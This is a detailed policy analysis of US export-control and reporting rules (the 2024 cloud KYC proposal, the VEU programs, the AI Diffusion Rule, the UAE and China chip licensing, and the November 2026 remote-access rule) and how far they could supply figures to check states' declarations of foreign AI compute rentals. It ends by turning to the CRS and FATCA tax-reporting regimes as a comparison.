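The revocation of Order 14110 did not withdraw the proposal, because a proposal remains pending until the agency acts on it. Commerce could probably still finalize the identity checks for American providers. It might also be able to keep the checks for foreign resellers, since Order 13984 already mentions sub-lessees. The AI reports would be much harder to justify without Order 14110.

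AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no clear sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal since then. The proposal is probably still pending as of December 2026, though that is uncertain, and a rule left unfinished this long may well never be completed.

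### Would it have supplied the figures for the cross-check?

Even at full strength, the rule would have left out most of what the cross-check compares:

| What the check needs | Customer file (kept by the provider) | Annual form (sent to Commerce) | AI training report (sent to Commerce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Yes | Foreign resellers only | Yes |
| Ultimate parent company | No, only individual owners | No | No, only individual owners |
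| Chip type | No | No | Yes |
| Number of chips | No | No | No, but an estimate of operations |
| Site of the chips | No | No | No |
| Dates | Times of access | No | Start and end of the training run |

Providers would have had to record the place from which the customer would use the service, not the location of the chips. For a Beijing company renting chips in Johor, the record would include Beijing but not Johor. That could help to identify the customer state, but not the host state.

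In the invented example, companies from B rent 30,000 H100-equivalents in A, of which B declares 12,000. Suppose every provider in A was an American firm covered by the rule, and a single company from B rented all 30,000 chips and trained one model on them for 90 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to about 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26. Commerce could have received truthful reports from every provider without learning that B's declaration was incomplete.

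The providers would still have had the chip counts in their billing systems, and Commerce could have asked for some of them. After a provider reported an AI training run, Commerce could have demanded more information about activities that raised national security concerns, presumably including the number and location of the chips. It could not have calculated a national total this way, because customers below the threshold would not have triggered a report.

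The annual form would have changed this if it had included three more lines, for accelerator capacity by the customer's parent company, by site and by period. The providers' foreign subsidiaries would also have had to file it.

The proposal also did not provide for sharing information with other governments. It required providers to prevent third parties from accessing identity records unless access was lawful or consistent with the rule, and it mentioned legal assistance treaties only as a factor in choosing special measures. If A's government had asked how many chips B's companies were renting on its soil, Commerce would first have had to collect the number, and would have needed some other legal authority to share it.

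## What do US approvals of overseas AI data centers require operators to report?

The US government can get information from cloud providers abroad even without a general rule like the 2024 proposal. Importing the most advanced American chips into many countries requires its permission, and in exchange it can ask the data center's operator to report how many chips it has and who uses them. It can ask this of foreign operators too, most of whom the 2024 proposal would have left out.

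As written, some of these terms came close to what the cross-check needs. But there is no public record of an operator filing a report under any of them, or of US officials inspecting a data center to see whether it complied.

### The Data Center Validated End User program

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has approved in advance, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a license each time. The program originally covered companies in China and India. On October 2, 2024, BIS extended it to data centers in every country where advanced chips needed a license, except Country Group D:5 countries. BIS expected about ten applications, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2024).

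In its application to BIS, an operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. It also had to disclose any dealings with companies on US sanctions lists and explain how much compute each type of work required. Its government had to assure the US that the chips would be safe and secure.

Once approved, the operator had to report to BIS every six months, by January 15 and July 15. Each report was to contain, "as appropriate":

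- a current inventory of the eligible items it had received
- the dates on which they arrived, and who received them
- a description of how the compute was being used
- a list of current customers, with a description of what each one used

The operator also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who could look at its records and check for misuse of the computing capacity. Firms that re-exported chips to an approved data center had to file their own half-yearly reports of quantities, values and destinations, which BIS could have compared with part of the inventory.

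This is close to a rental record, but a "description" of what a customer uses doesn't have to include a number. In the invented example, an operator in A could name a company from B and add that it trains language models, without revealing whether it rents 300 chips or 30,000. Operators also didn't have to report the customer's ultimate parent. BIS could have asked for both the number and the parent in the letter approving a particular operator, since it meant to tailor the conditions to each case.

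BIS publishes the names of its validated end users, usually with exact locations. For example, the entry for the Chinese subsidiary of the chip maker AMD lists building numbers on a Shanghai road. The public would therefore have learned which data centers were in the program, but not how many chips they had. No data center operator is publicly known to have been approved, so it may be that none ever had to file a report.

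### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to any country and split the data center program in two. A universal VEU, headquartered in the US or a close ally, could build in many countries under one approval, while a national VEU needed approval for a particular country. BIS said national approval was for operators that owned their computing capacity, so it would not have covered a reseller that leased its chips.

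BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required approved operators to report each February 1 and August 1 on themselves, their parent companies and their subsidiaries. The main parts of the report were a count of chips by type, covering purchases, transfers and installations at each facility, and a breakdown of the group's total computing power. The breakdown included chips that had arrived but were not yet installed, and any losses through damage, failure, relocation or resale.

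BIS needed figures for the whole group because it had set caps on where the chips could go. A universal VEU could install no more than 25% of its total TPP outside the US and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A provider with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put at most 250,000 in those other countries combined, and 70,000 in, say, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American providers also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US.

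Honest reports of this kind would have supplied much of the inventory that a host state is supposed to declare. But read literally, the rule required the facility-by-facility count only in the US and its close allies, which would have left out the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where BIS had the most reason to ask. That was probably a drafting mistake. The breakdown of total computing power covered every country except Macau and those in Group D:5.

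The new guidelines did not require operators to include customers in their half-yearly reports. Operators still had to know where customers were headquartered, because they needed BIS's permission to train the largest models for any customer headquartered outside the allied countries. They also had to log how customers used the machines, keep compliance records for five years and give BIS those records on request. BIS could audit both the records and the buildings. As in the 2024 proposal, operators would have held most of the information about customers until someone requested it.

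None of this took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The first half-yearly reports would have been due that August. The reporting terms stayed in the export regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the rule and abolished the Data Center VEU program with it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

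### Microsoft, G42 and Humain

In the Gulf, the US has relied on individual deals. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that the two companies had given binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires either company to report chips or customers, or which government would get the reports.

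The US and the UAE signed a broader framework in May 2025. It included a 1-gigawatt AI data center, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt can power about 500,000 accelerators.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, about as many as ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have. Commerce made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, so the companies may have been filing reports since then. The department did not publish what they had to report or how often.

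The US Bureau of Industry and Security has an export control officer in the UAE who could have checked such reports, though the officer works with local authorities mainly to stop smuggling. It is not public whether anyone has visited a G42 data center to compare its customers with those listed in a report.

### License-free access for the UAE

Eight months later the US dropped the license requirement for much of the UAE. The text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which appeared on July 14, 2026, and took effect retroactively from July 10. It allows three groups to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

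- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else still needs a license, although other companies can ask to join the list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that BIS will consider an applicant's track record and ability to comply with the rules. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS has promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

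Exporters still have to report, but there is no sign that operators do. Exporters must keep records and file export declarations, so the US government should know roughly how many chips it has let into the UAE. The rule does not require approved recipients to report how many chips they are running or who rents them. A license would have let BIS set such conditions each time, and BIS expects the change to reduce license applications by about 50 a year.

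It's less clear what happened to the conditions on the chips that G42 had already bought. Under the 2024 VEU program, conditions on particular items ended once those items no longer needed a license. If G42's licenses worked the same way, its duty to report lasted eight months at most.

Exporters will probably still have to ask G42 about its customers before they ship more chips. The July rule did not exempt approved recipients from the export controls on particular uses and users, and those controls include the data center rule of November 2026.

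G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April 2027 by applying again or by becoming "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define. If they moved their headquarters to the US, the chips they use in Abu Dhabi would switch from the UAE's entry to the American one in any accounts that assign chips to the country where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, although nothing at the data center would have changed.

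The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* reports that Saudi Arabia is not in the UAE's new country group. Humain's chips therefore presumably still come with reporting conditions.

### H200s for China

The most specific questions about remote users are in a rule on exports to China itself, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS now considers license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as NVIDIA's H200, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. It previously presumed it would refuse these applications.

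The exporter has to find out several things from the ultimate consignee, the company in China that will receive the chips:

- its KYC procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users, such as military and intelligence bodies
- the physical security of its site
- the names of any intended IaaS customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there

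If the consignee rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the consignee won't pass models trained on them to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely confirm that exporters' certifications are accurate, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule doesn't mention visits to the Chinese data center, which would presumably need Beijing's permission.

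Unlike the 2024 proposal, this rule requires the exporter to report a customer's ultimate parent. But most of the customers on the list will be Chinese companies using chips in China, which is domestic use. A German company that rented the same chips would not have to be listed. The exporter submits the names when it applies for the license and does not have to update them regularly, so the list will go out of date as customers change.

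The number of chips is more useful. An exporter has to give BIS its sales figures to show that, for each product, it has sent no more than half as much computing power to China as to American customers. If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s within the US, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. BIS could add up the deliveries and compare the total with what China declared as a host state.

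The customer list is weaker evidence because Beijing could tell the data center to omit a customer, and the American exporter would have no obvious way to notice.

### Who can see the reports?

Under *Part 748* of its regulations, BIS keeps information about license applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary or the head of BIS approves its release. Reports from validated end users are not strictly license applications, but BIS would probably have treated them the same way.

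| Arrangement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU program, 2024 | The reporting terms, and the names of any approved operators | Inventories, customer lists and approval letters |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | The reporting terms and the caps | No known reports |
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | That the assurances exist | Their text |
| G42 and Humain, 2025 | The maximum number of chips | The reporting conditions, and any reports |
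| License-free access for the UAE, 2026 | The names of approved companies | Chip numbers, sites and customers |
| Exports to China, 2026 | What an exporter must submit | Applications and lists of remote users |

The UAE list gives less information than the older lists of validated end users. In BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, the address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved", so a reader cannot tell which buildings the chips may be in.

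For the cross-check, other governments' access to the figures matters more than the public's. The confidentiality rule covers public release and leaves open whether Commerce could share the information privately with an ally or an international body. But none of these arrangements gives the host state a right to a copy, even of a report about a building on its own territory.

### What do the host states think?

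The host governments have published very little about the reporting conditions. The UAE's press presented the 2026 change as a promotion. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), in Gulf News, called the country the first Arab nation to reach this trusted status. The Straits Times notes that the UAE is also the only member of its new group outside the multilateral export control regimes.

In return for fewer conditions on its chips, the UAE offered the US more than information about its data centers. BIS (2026) notes that the UAE renewed its promise to match its investments at home with investments in AI infrastructure in the US. The rule also cites Emirati support against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the US. Smaller countries that want the same chips may not be able to offer as much.

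Gulf governments have reasons to prefer fewer reports. Many of G42's customers are likely to be Emirati public bodies, and a customer list would show the US government which ministries rent AI chips and what they use them for. The US would be unlikely to give the UAE a similar list for data centers in Virginia. Host governments may still accept the conditions because they would otherwise get no chips, but they will then see the reports as a concession and try to bargain them away later.

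China's position is different because the January 2026 rule applies its requirements to the Chinese company that wants the chips, not to the Chinese government. Beijing could still stop the company from providing the information. China's Data Security Law already restricts handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies, and officials might apply it to a list of cloud customers.

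### How much would the reports add to the cross-check?

The reports would be detailed, but they would cover few chips. If the 70,000 GB300s approved for G42 and Humain each count as one B200, they equal about 160,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of what chip makers sold from 2022 to 2025.

They would also cover the wrong places, because before November 2026 BIS did not enforce its license requirements for ordinary providers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. Those providers needed no approval and had no conditions to meet. Aolani could build a cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia without telling BIS anything about its customers, while G42 needed permission to build one for Emirati ministries.

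Even in the Gulf, operators that accept the conditions are unlikely to have many undeclared Chinese customers. The 2024 VEU program allowed BIS to bar an operator from supplying countries of concern with more than a set amount of computing power. A provider that earned most of its money from Chinese companies would have had little reason to apply, and one that took on a forbidden customer after approval would probably not have reported it.

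Reports from approved sites could still help by showing which chips a foreign state's companies are not using. Suppose state A has 100,000 H100-equivalents, approved operators run 80,000 of them, and inspectors confirm those operators' reports that they have no customers from B. That leaves only 20,000 for B's companies, so if they are said to use 30,000 in A, as in the invented example, at least one of these claims is wrong. This check works only if approved operators run most of the country's chips, which might become true of the UAE.

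But the US gave up the UAE operators' reports just as the number of chips there was about to grow. In August 2025 it also decided to end VEU status for foreign-owned chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). An international agreement would need figures every year, in the same form, regardless of relations between Washington and the host country. Conditions that one government negotiates with one company at a time, and can drop as a favor, are a poor way to get those figures.

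## What did the US remote-access rule of November 2026 change?

In November 2026 the US began to require licenses for supplying AI chips to foreign data centers that rent a lot of capacity to Chinese companies. Earlier US reporting conditions applied only to companies that needed BIS's approval for a particular site or sale. The new rule covers any data center outside the US that runs controlled American chips, so BIS will probably learn more about who rents them. But much of the customer information will stay in company files, and the rule requires information only about customers linked to countries on an American list.

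*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19. As an interim final rule, it binds companies immediately, while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

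### The 12 million TPP threshold

Section 744.24 of the export regulations now requires a license to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if the shipper has "knowledge" that the data center gives, or will give, companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A company counts as being from one of those places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Country Group D:5, including Russia and Iran, but the known large rentals are by Chinese companies.

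National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is low. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Order 14110. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. All the leases documented so far are well above the new threshold. Even ByteDance's roughly 2,000 B200s in Norway are at about six times that level.

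A low threshold suits the cross-check, but the rule counts what a data center supplies and does not add up what a customer rents from different providers. A Chinese company could apparently still stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals among unrelated providers.

If one data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each rental is below the threshold but the total is above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine the rentals.

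An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's chips among its own "linked data centers." Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers networked sites that can "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole." An operator that runs 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta as one pool for a Chinese customer provides 12.7 million TPP, so the rule applies. If the two sites are really separate, each provides only 6.3 million.

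Large cloud providers connect most of their data centers in some way, so it may be hard to say where a linked group ends. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping the compute for restricted customers separate. That would also help the cross-check, because each host state's declaration has to be compared with a figure for that country alone, and a total for a group that spans Malaysia and Indonesia doesn't show how many chips are in either.

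The section does not cover data centers in the US because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without the section stopping it or producing a record of the rental. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, at least for identity checks.

### Changes of use and indirect customers

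A data center's tenants can change after the chips are shipped, so BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even if the chips stay in the same racks. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s to serve a Japanese company. If that company leaves and Tencent takes over 800 of the chips, the operator needs a license. Whoever has the chips must get the license, even if they had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centers run by American companies.

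Using a foreign server maker doesn't get around the rules either. US export rules often don't apply to a foreign-made product when American parts are only a small share of its value. The November rule removes that exemption for companies that know of a prohibited use, so the rules still cover NVIDIA chips in a Taiwanese server.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble extends this to a customer from another country that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or only provides models to it. This includes finished models, whose users don't rent chips. It's unclear how an operator would count the capacity. If a Singaporean developer serves a thousand companies from the same 10,000 H100s and one of them is Chinese, the operator might count all 10,000 chips or a tiny fraction of them.

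### What information does the rule produce?

The most far-reaching demand is that a chip seller, to show that it did not know of a prohibited use, must obtain information about the foreign data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The information must cover whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

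This gives a data center a much stronger motive to investigate its customers than a fine would, because it may be unable to buy chips if it doesn't. It also fixes the main gap in the 2024 form, which had no line for a parent company. The preamble says looking at ownership should keep companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs." Megaspeed's separation from a Chinese gaming company shows why BIS would worry about that.

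But the information goes from the data center to its supplier, and BIS sees it only on request. It may not include the customers' names, because the supplier might accept a credible statement that none of them has a restricted owner. Such a statement would not show which other countries the customers come from, so it would not distinguish a German customer from an Indian one.

A seller has to apply to BIS for a license before shipping chips to a data center above the threshold, and an operator has to apply before a change of use puts one over the threshold. Applications would presumably name the restricted customer and its capacity, since BIS reviews them case by case and would struggle to judge them without this information. BIS still presumes it will refuse most direct sales to China, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting permission to rent the most advanced chips than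 to buy them.

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must have a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks BIS has the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. The rule is also vague about the penalty, stating only that operators without a license would "face future export restrictions."

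If every affected operator applied, BIS would have the first official count of the chips that Chinese companies rent outside China and the US. It could then check the published estimates of around a million H100-equivalents. But operators who expect a refusal have little reason to apply. They may instead drop the customer before the deadline, and then only their own files will show how much it had rented.

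A third source of information is the exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. A supplier that uses the exception has to send BIS the customer's identity, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed, Katten reports. This could matter for ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations. The chips can be used only for these systems, so a cluster that also trained a chatbot at night would not qualify.

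These filings would come closest to a rental record, although they cover the use that worries BIS least. An operator would also find it hard to confirm that customers use the compute only for that purpose, since cloud providers don't normally look at what their customers run. It is also unclear how long the exception lasts. Katten notes that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license, which seems to contradict the exception.

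The monthly reports under section 743.10 concern shipments. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt, provided that the exporter reports each shipment by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, a report must include:

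- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export-control category and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

If an exporter sent 5,000 B300s to Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary, BIS would learn that 270 million TPP had arrived and that Microsoft was the ultimate parent. It would probably not learn who rented the chips. "Additional end users" could conceivably include cloud customers, but BIS long held that they do not receive the hardware.

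| Information | Who supplies it | Does BIS get it? | Does it name the renter? | Does it give the capacity rented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC records | Data center, to the chip seller | Only on request | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| License applications | Seller or data center | Yes | Presumably | Presumably |
| Recommender filings | Supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly reports | Exporter | Yes | Probably not | No, only the chips shipped |

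The monthly reports would still be useful for checking a host state's inventory. Other buyers in the five countries need licenses, so the reports and license applications together should give BIS a record of most lawful new shipments there. Neither source covers chips that were already in those countries before November 2026.

The best customer data may be compute totals that the rule does not explicitly require anyone to report. Katten advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group, across linked sites, and compare it with the threshold. An operator that follows this advice will have a running total for each restricted parent company, which is most of what the cross-check needs for China. To use these totals, BIS would have to request them every year, broken down by host state, and extend them to customers from every other country.

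A deeper problem with using these records to verify declarations is that the rule exists to restrict the same rentals that providers must report. In the invented example, companies from B rent 30,000 H100-equivalents in A. If B were a D:5 country, a provider that honestly reported its share of these rentals might lose the customer. If the customer left, there would be nothing to compare with B's declaration, and if it stayed under another name, the records would be false. An agreement that required states to declare their compute without forbidding rentals would give providers less reason to lie.

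### Did some rentals already need a license?

BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

The November rule also reinterprets an existing requirement. Since 2023, the regulations have required a license for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this phrase has always covered more than the company that receives the chips. The preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, extends it to chips that such a company buys indirectly and to data centers where it is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user."

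The older requirement, read this way, and the new one cover different cases:

| Data center | Rented to a Chinese company | Older requirement, as BIS now reads it | New section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 (40%, 63 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60%, 9.5 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 (60%, 95 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

A cluster built mainly for one Chinese customer, as Aolani's in Malaysia reportedly was for ByteDance, would therefore have needed a license from the start. Aolani has said that it follows all export controls, and BIS's advice over the years had given it good reason to think so. Steptoe wonders whether renting whole servers to Chinese customers is still viable, since such a customer could easily be the main user.

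BIS's reading has some support. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data center built for one tenant is in an ordinary sense for that tenant. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had also reminded exporters that they still needed licenses for chips that were for such companies, even though it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But in the same guidance, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* summarizes it, the Bureau reassured operators that bona fide data centers that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips. A reader of that guidance could easily have missed that renting out most of a data center to a Chinese company was an offense.

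The lawyers are mostly unconvinced. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. Their criticism seems fair, because if BIS thought in 2023 that it had banned these rentals, it had three years to say so while companies spent billions of dollars on them.

The claim about future rentals is stronger. US export law already regulates what people do with American goods abroad, and the regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user. Someone who buys a controlled machine for a hospital can't simply turn it over to a weapons program. It is less clear whether a new tenant on the same servers counts as such a change or is only a new customer for a service. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for every part of the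 rule, particularly where a foreign company provides the service.

The dispute also affects the records. BIS wants companies that broke the older requirement to submit voluntary self-disclosures, which could reveal who rented what in past years. But a company that discloses would be admitting a violation under an interpretation it may think is wrong. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first, and many lawyers will presumably advise against disclosing.

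### Two bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question of authority by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill would add remote access to what the Commerce Department may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's rules. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law by November 18, 2026. Its supporters have until this Congress ends in early January 2027 to get it through the Senate, perhaps as part of a larger bill such as the annual defense authorization. After that, they would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

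The strongest argument for the bill is that it would replace a disputed reading of the word "for" with an explicit power. It might also let BIS control rentals in American data centers, which the November rule leaves out. BIS campaigned for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. That is awkward for BIS's current position, because if Congress now grants the power, companies can argue that BIS did not have it in 2023.

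Heim and Egan point out that a provider can cut off a rented chip, which is a reason not to use such a power to ban rentals. Chinese customers who can't rent American chips will also have more reason to buy Chinese ones, over which the US has no such control. These are mainly objections to a ban, and the same power could instead be used to make providers report their foreign customers, which would be far more useful for the cross-check. Under the bill, BIS would still have to write a rule specifying what providers must submit.

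The Cloud Security Act would rely on voluntary reporting by cloud providers. This is easier for the industry to accept, and a provider that notices something suspicious may welcome an official place to report it. It would also avoid a fight over whether BIS can compel a foreign company to describe its customers. But voluntary reports are a weak source of national totals, because the providers that earn the most from undeclared customers have the least reason to file, and incomplete records can't confirm a declaration.

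### NVIDIA's 50% limit

Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that NVIDIA acted on its own before the rule, telling data center operators earlier in November to limit remote access so that 51% of their business came from companies outside China. That would keep Chinese companies' share just below the level at which BIS now says a license was always required.

NVIDIA's limit, as reported, applies to a share of business, while BIS's applies to a share of a data center's compute. An operator could therefore earn 40% of its revenue from Chinese customers and still have one site that serves only them. Neither is much of a limit on a large operator. One with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and comply with NVIDIA's terms, although that is about 65 times the threshold in the new rule and the operator would still need a license from BIS.

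A supplier is well placed to enforce such a limit because it can refuse to sell an operator the next generation of chips. Enforcement would require figures on each operator's Chinese business, which would give NVIDIA information about many providers that BIS has never had. But NVIDIA also wants to keep selling chips to these operators, and Tom's Hardware considers it unclear how well the approach has worked.

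### Reactions in China, the five countries and the industry

In China, academics and analysts expected the rule to hurt AI developers and help chip makers. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who thinks higher costs will slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chip makers with the whole domestic market. Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University says Beijing wants a shift to domestic technology in the long run. The consultant Paul Triolo says Chinese developers still tell him they prefer NVIDIA's chips. Domestic makers have not kept up with demand, though he thinks that could change from 2027.

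The rule came out in the same week that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where AI and export controls were expected to be on the agenda, so Beijing may see the licenses as something to bargain over. If the US relaxed the licensing requirement in a trade deal, it would also lose any information about Chinese customers that it got from the applications, much as it gave up the reports from the UAE.

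When BIS decides on licenses, it will consider how effective the five countries' export controls are and how well they cooperate with it. It also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with measures that include import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use would help it show that it is paying attention.

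A host government might hesitate to go further and collect rental records, because without them it can say it did not know about violations. If it learns that a Chinese company is renting 5,000 chips without a license, it has to act or risk being accused of tolerating evasion. Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to punish governments for violations they report themselves.

Many cloud providers don't have the information they now need. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to ask who its customers' customers are, so the operator may have to renegotiate them. Katten wants new contracts to forbid unauthorized resale and allow audits, and advises lenders to check a data center's customers before financing it. Such clauses would make rental records more reliable even if BIS never sees the records.

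Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS may well revise both. But the comment period ends less than a month before existing operators must have their licenses, so most of them will have to decide under the current rule whether to keep their Chinese customers.

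## How well do third-party reports on foreign customers work in taxation?

Cloud providers have barely started to report on their foreign customers, but banks have been doing it for about ten years. Banks report the accounts that foreigners hold with them, governments exchange the reports, and each tax authority compares what it receives with what its taxpayers declared. This works well for accounts that people hold in their own names, but much less well for accounts held through companies. That is a bad sign for compute, where almost every customer big enough to matter is a company.

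### How the reports travel

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) dates from 2014. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, developed it with the G20. Before then, a tax authority had to ask another government for information and give grounds for suspicion, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review of the system's first decade. Under the CRS the reports are automatic:

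1. A bank establishes where each account holder is resident for tax purposes.
2. It reports foreign residents' balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling financial assets to its own tax authority.
3. Each September, that authority sends the reports to the account holders' countries of residence.
4. The receiving authority matches each report to a taxpayer and checks it against the tax return.

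The balance is a year-end figure, so like a count of chips on December 31, it can miss what was held earlier in the year. But the interest and dividends cover the whole year.

A country can receive reports only if it can also send them and keep them confidential. Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its data safeguards, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). China sent reports to 81 partners that year. Russia's entry has been "No data" since 2022.

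The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) gives the latest totals. In 2024, governments exchanged information on over 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion. Tax authorities in 116 jurisdictions have started to exchange reports. Nearly all the jurisdictions the OECD assessed have the necessary laws, but the OECD rates only 63% as "On Track" in putting them into practice.

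The United States is not part of the CRS. It has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), in force since 2014, which makes foreign banks report their American customers. Most banks report to their own government, which passes the information to the US tax authority. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments it receives from the US. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* recommends that the US join the CRS and that the CRS adopt a similar penalty.

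In many of its FATCA agreements, the US acknowledged that it should send its partners as much information as it receives. It does not yet do so, and *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) describes FATCA as mainly a way for the US to receive information.

### Who is behind a company?

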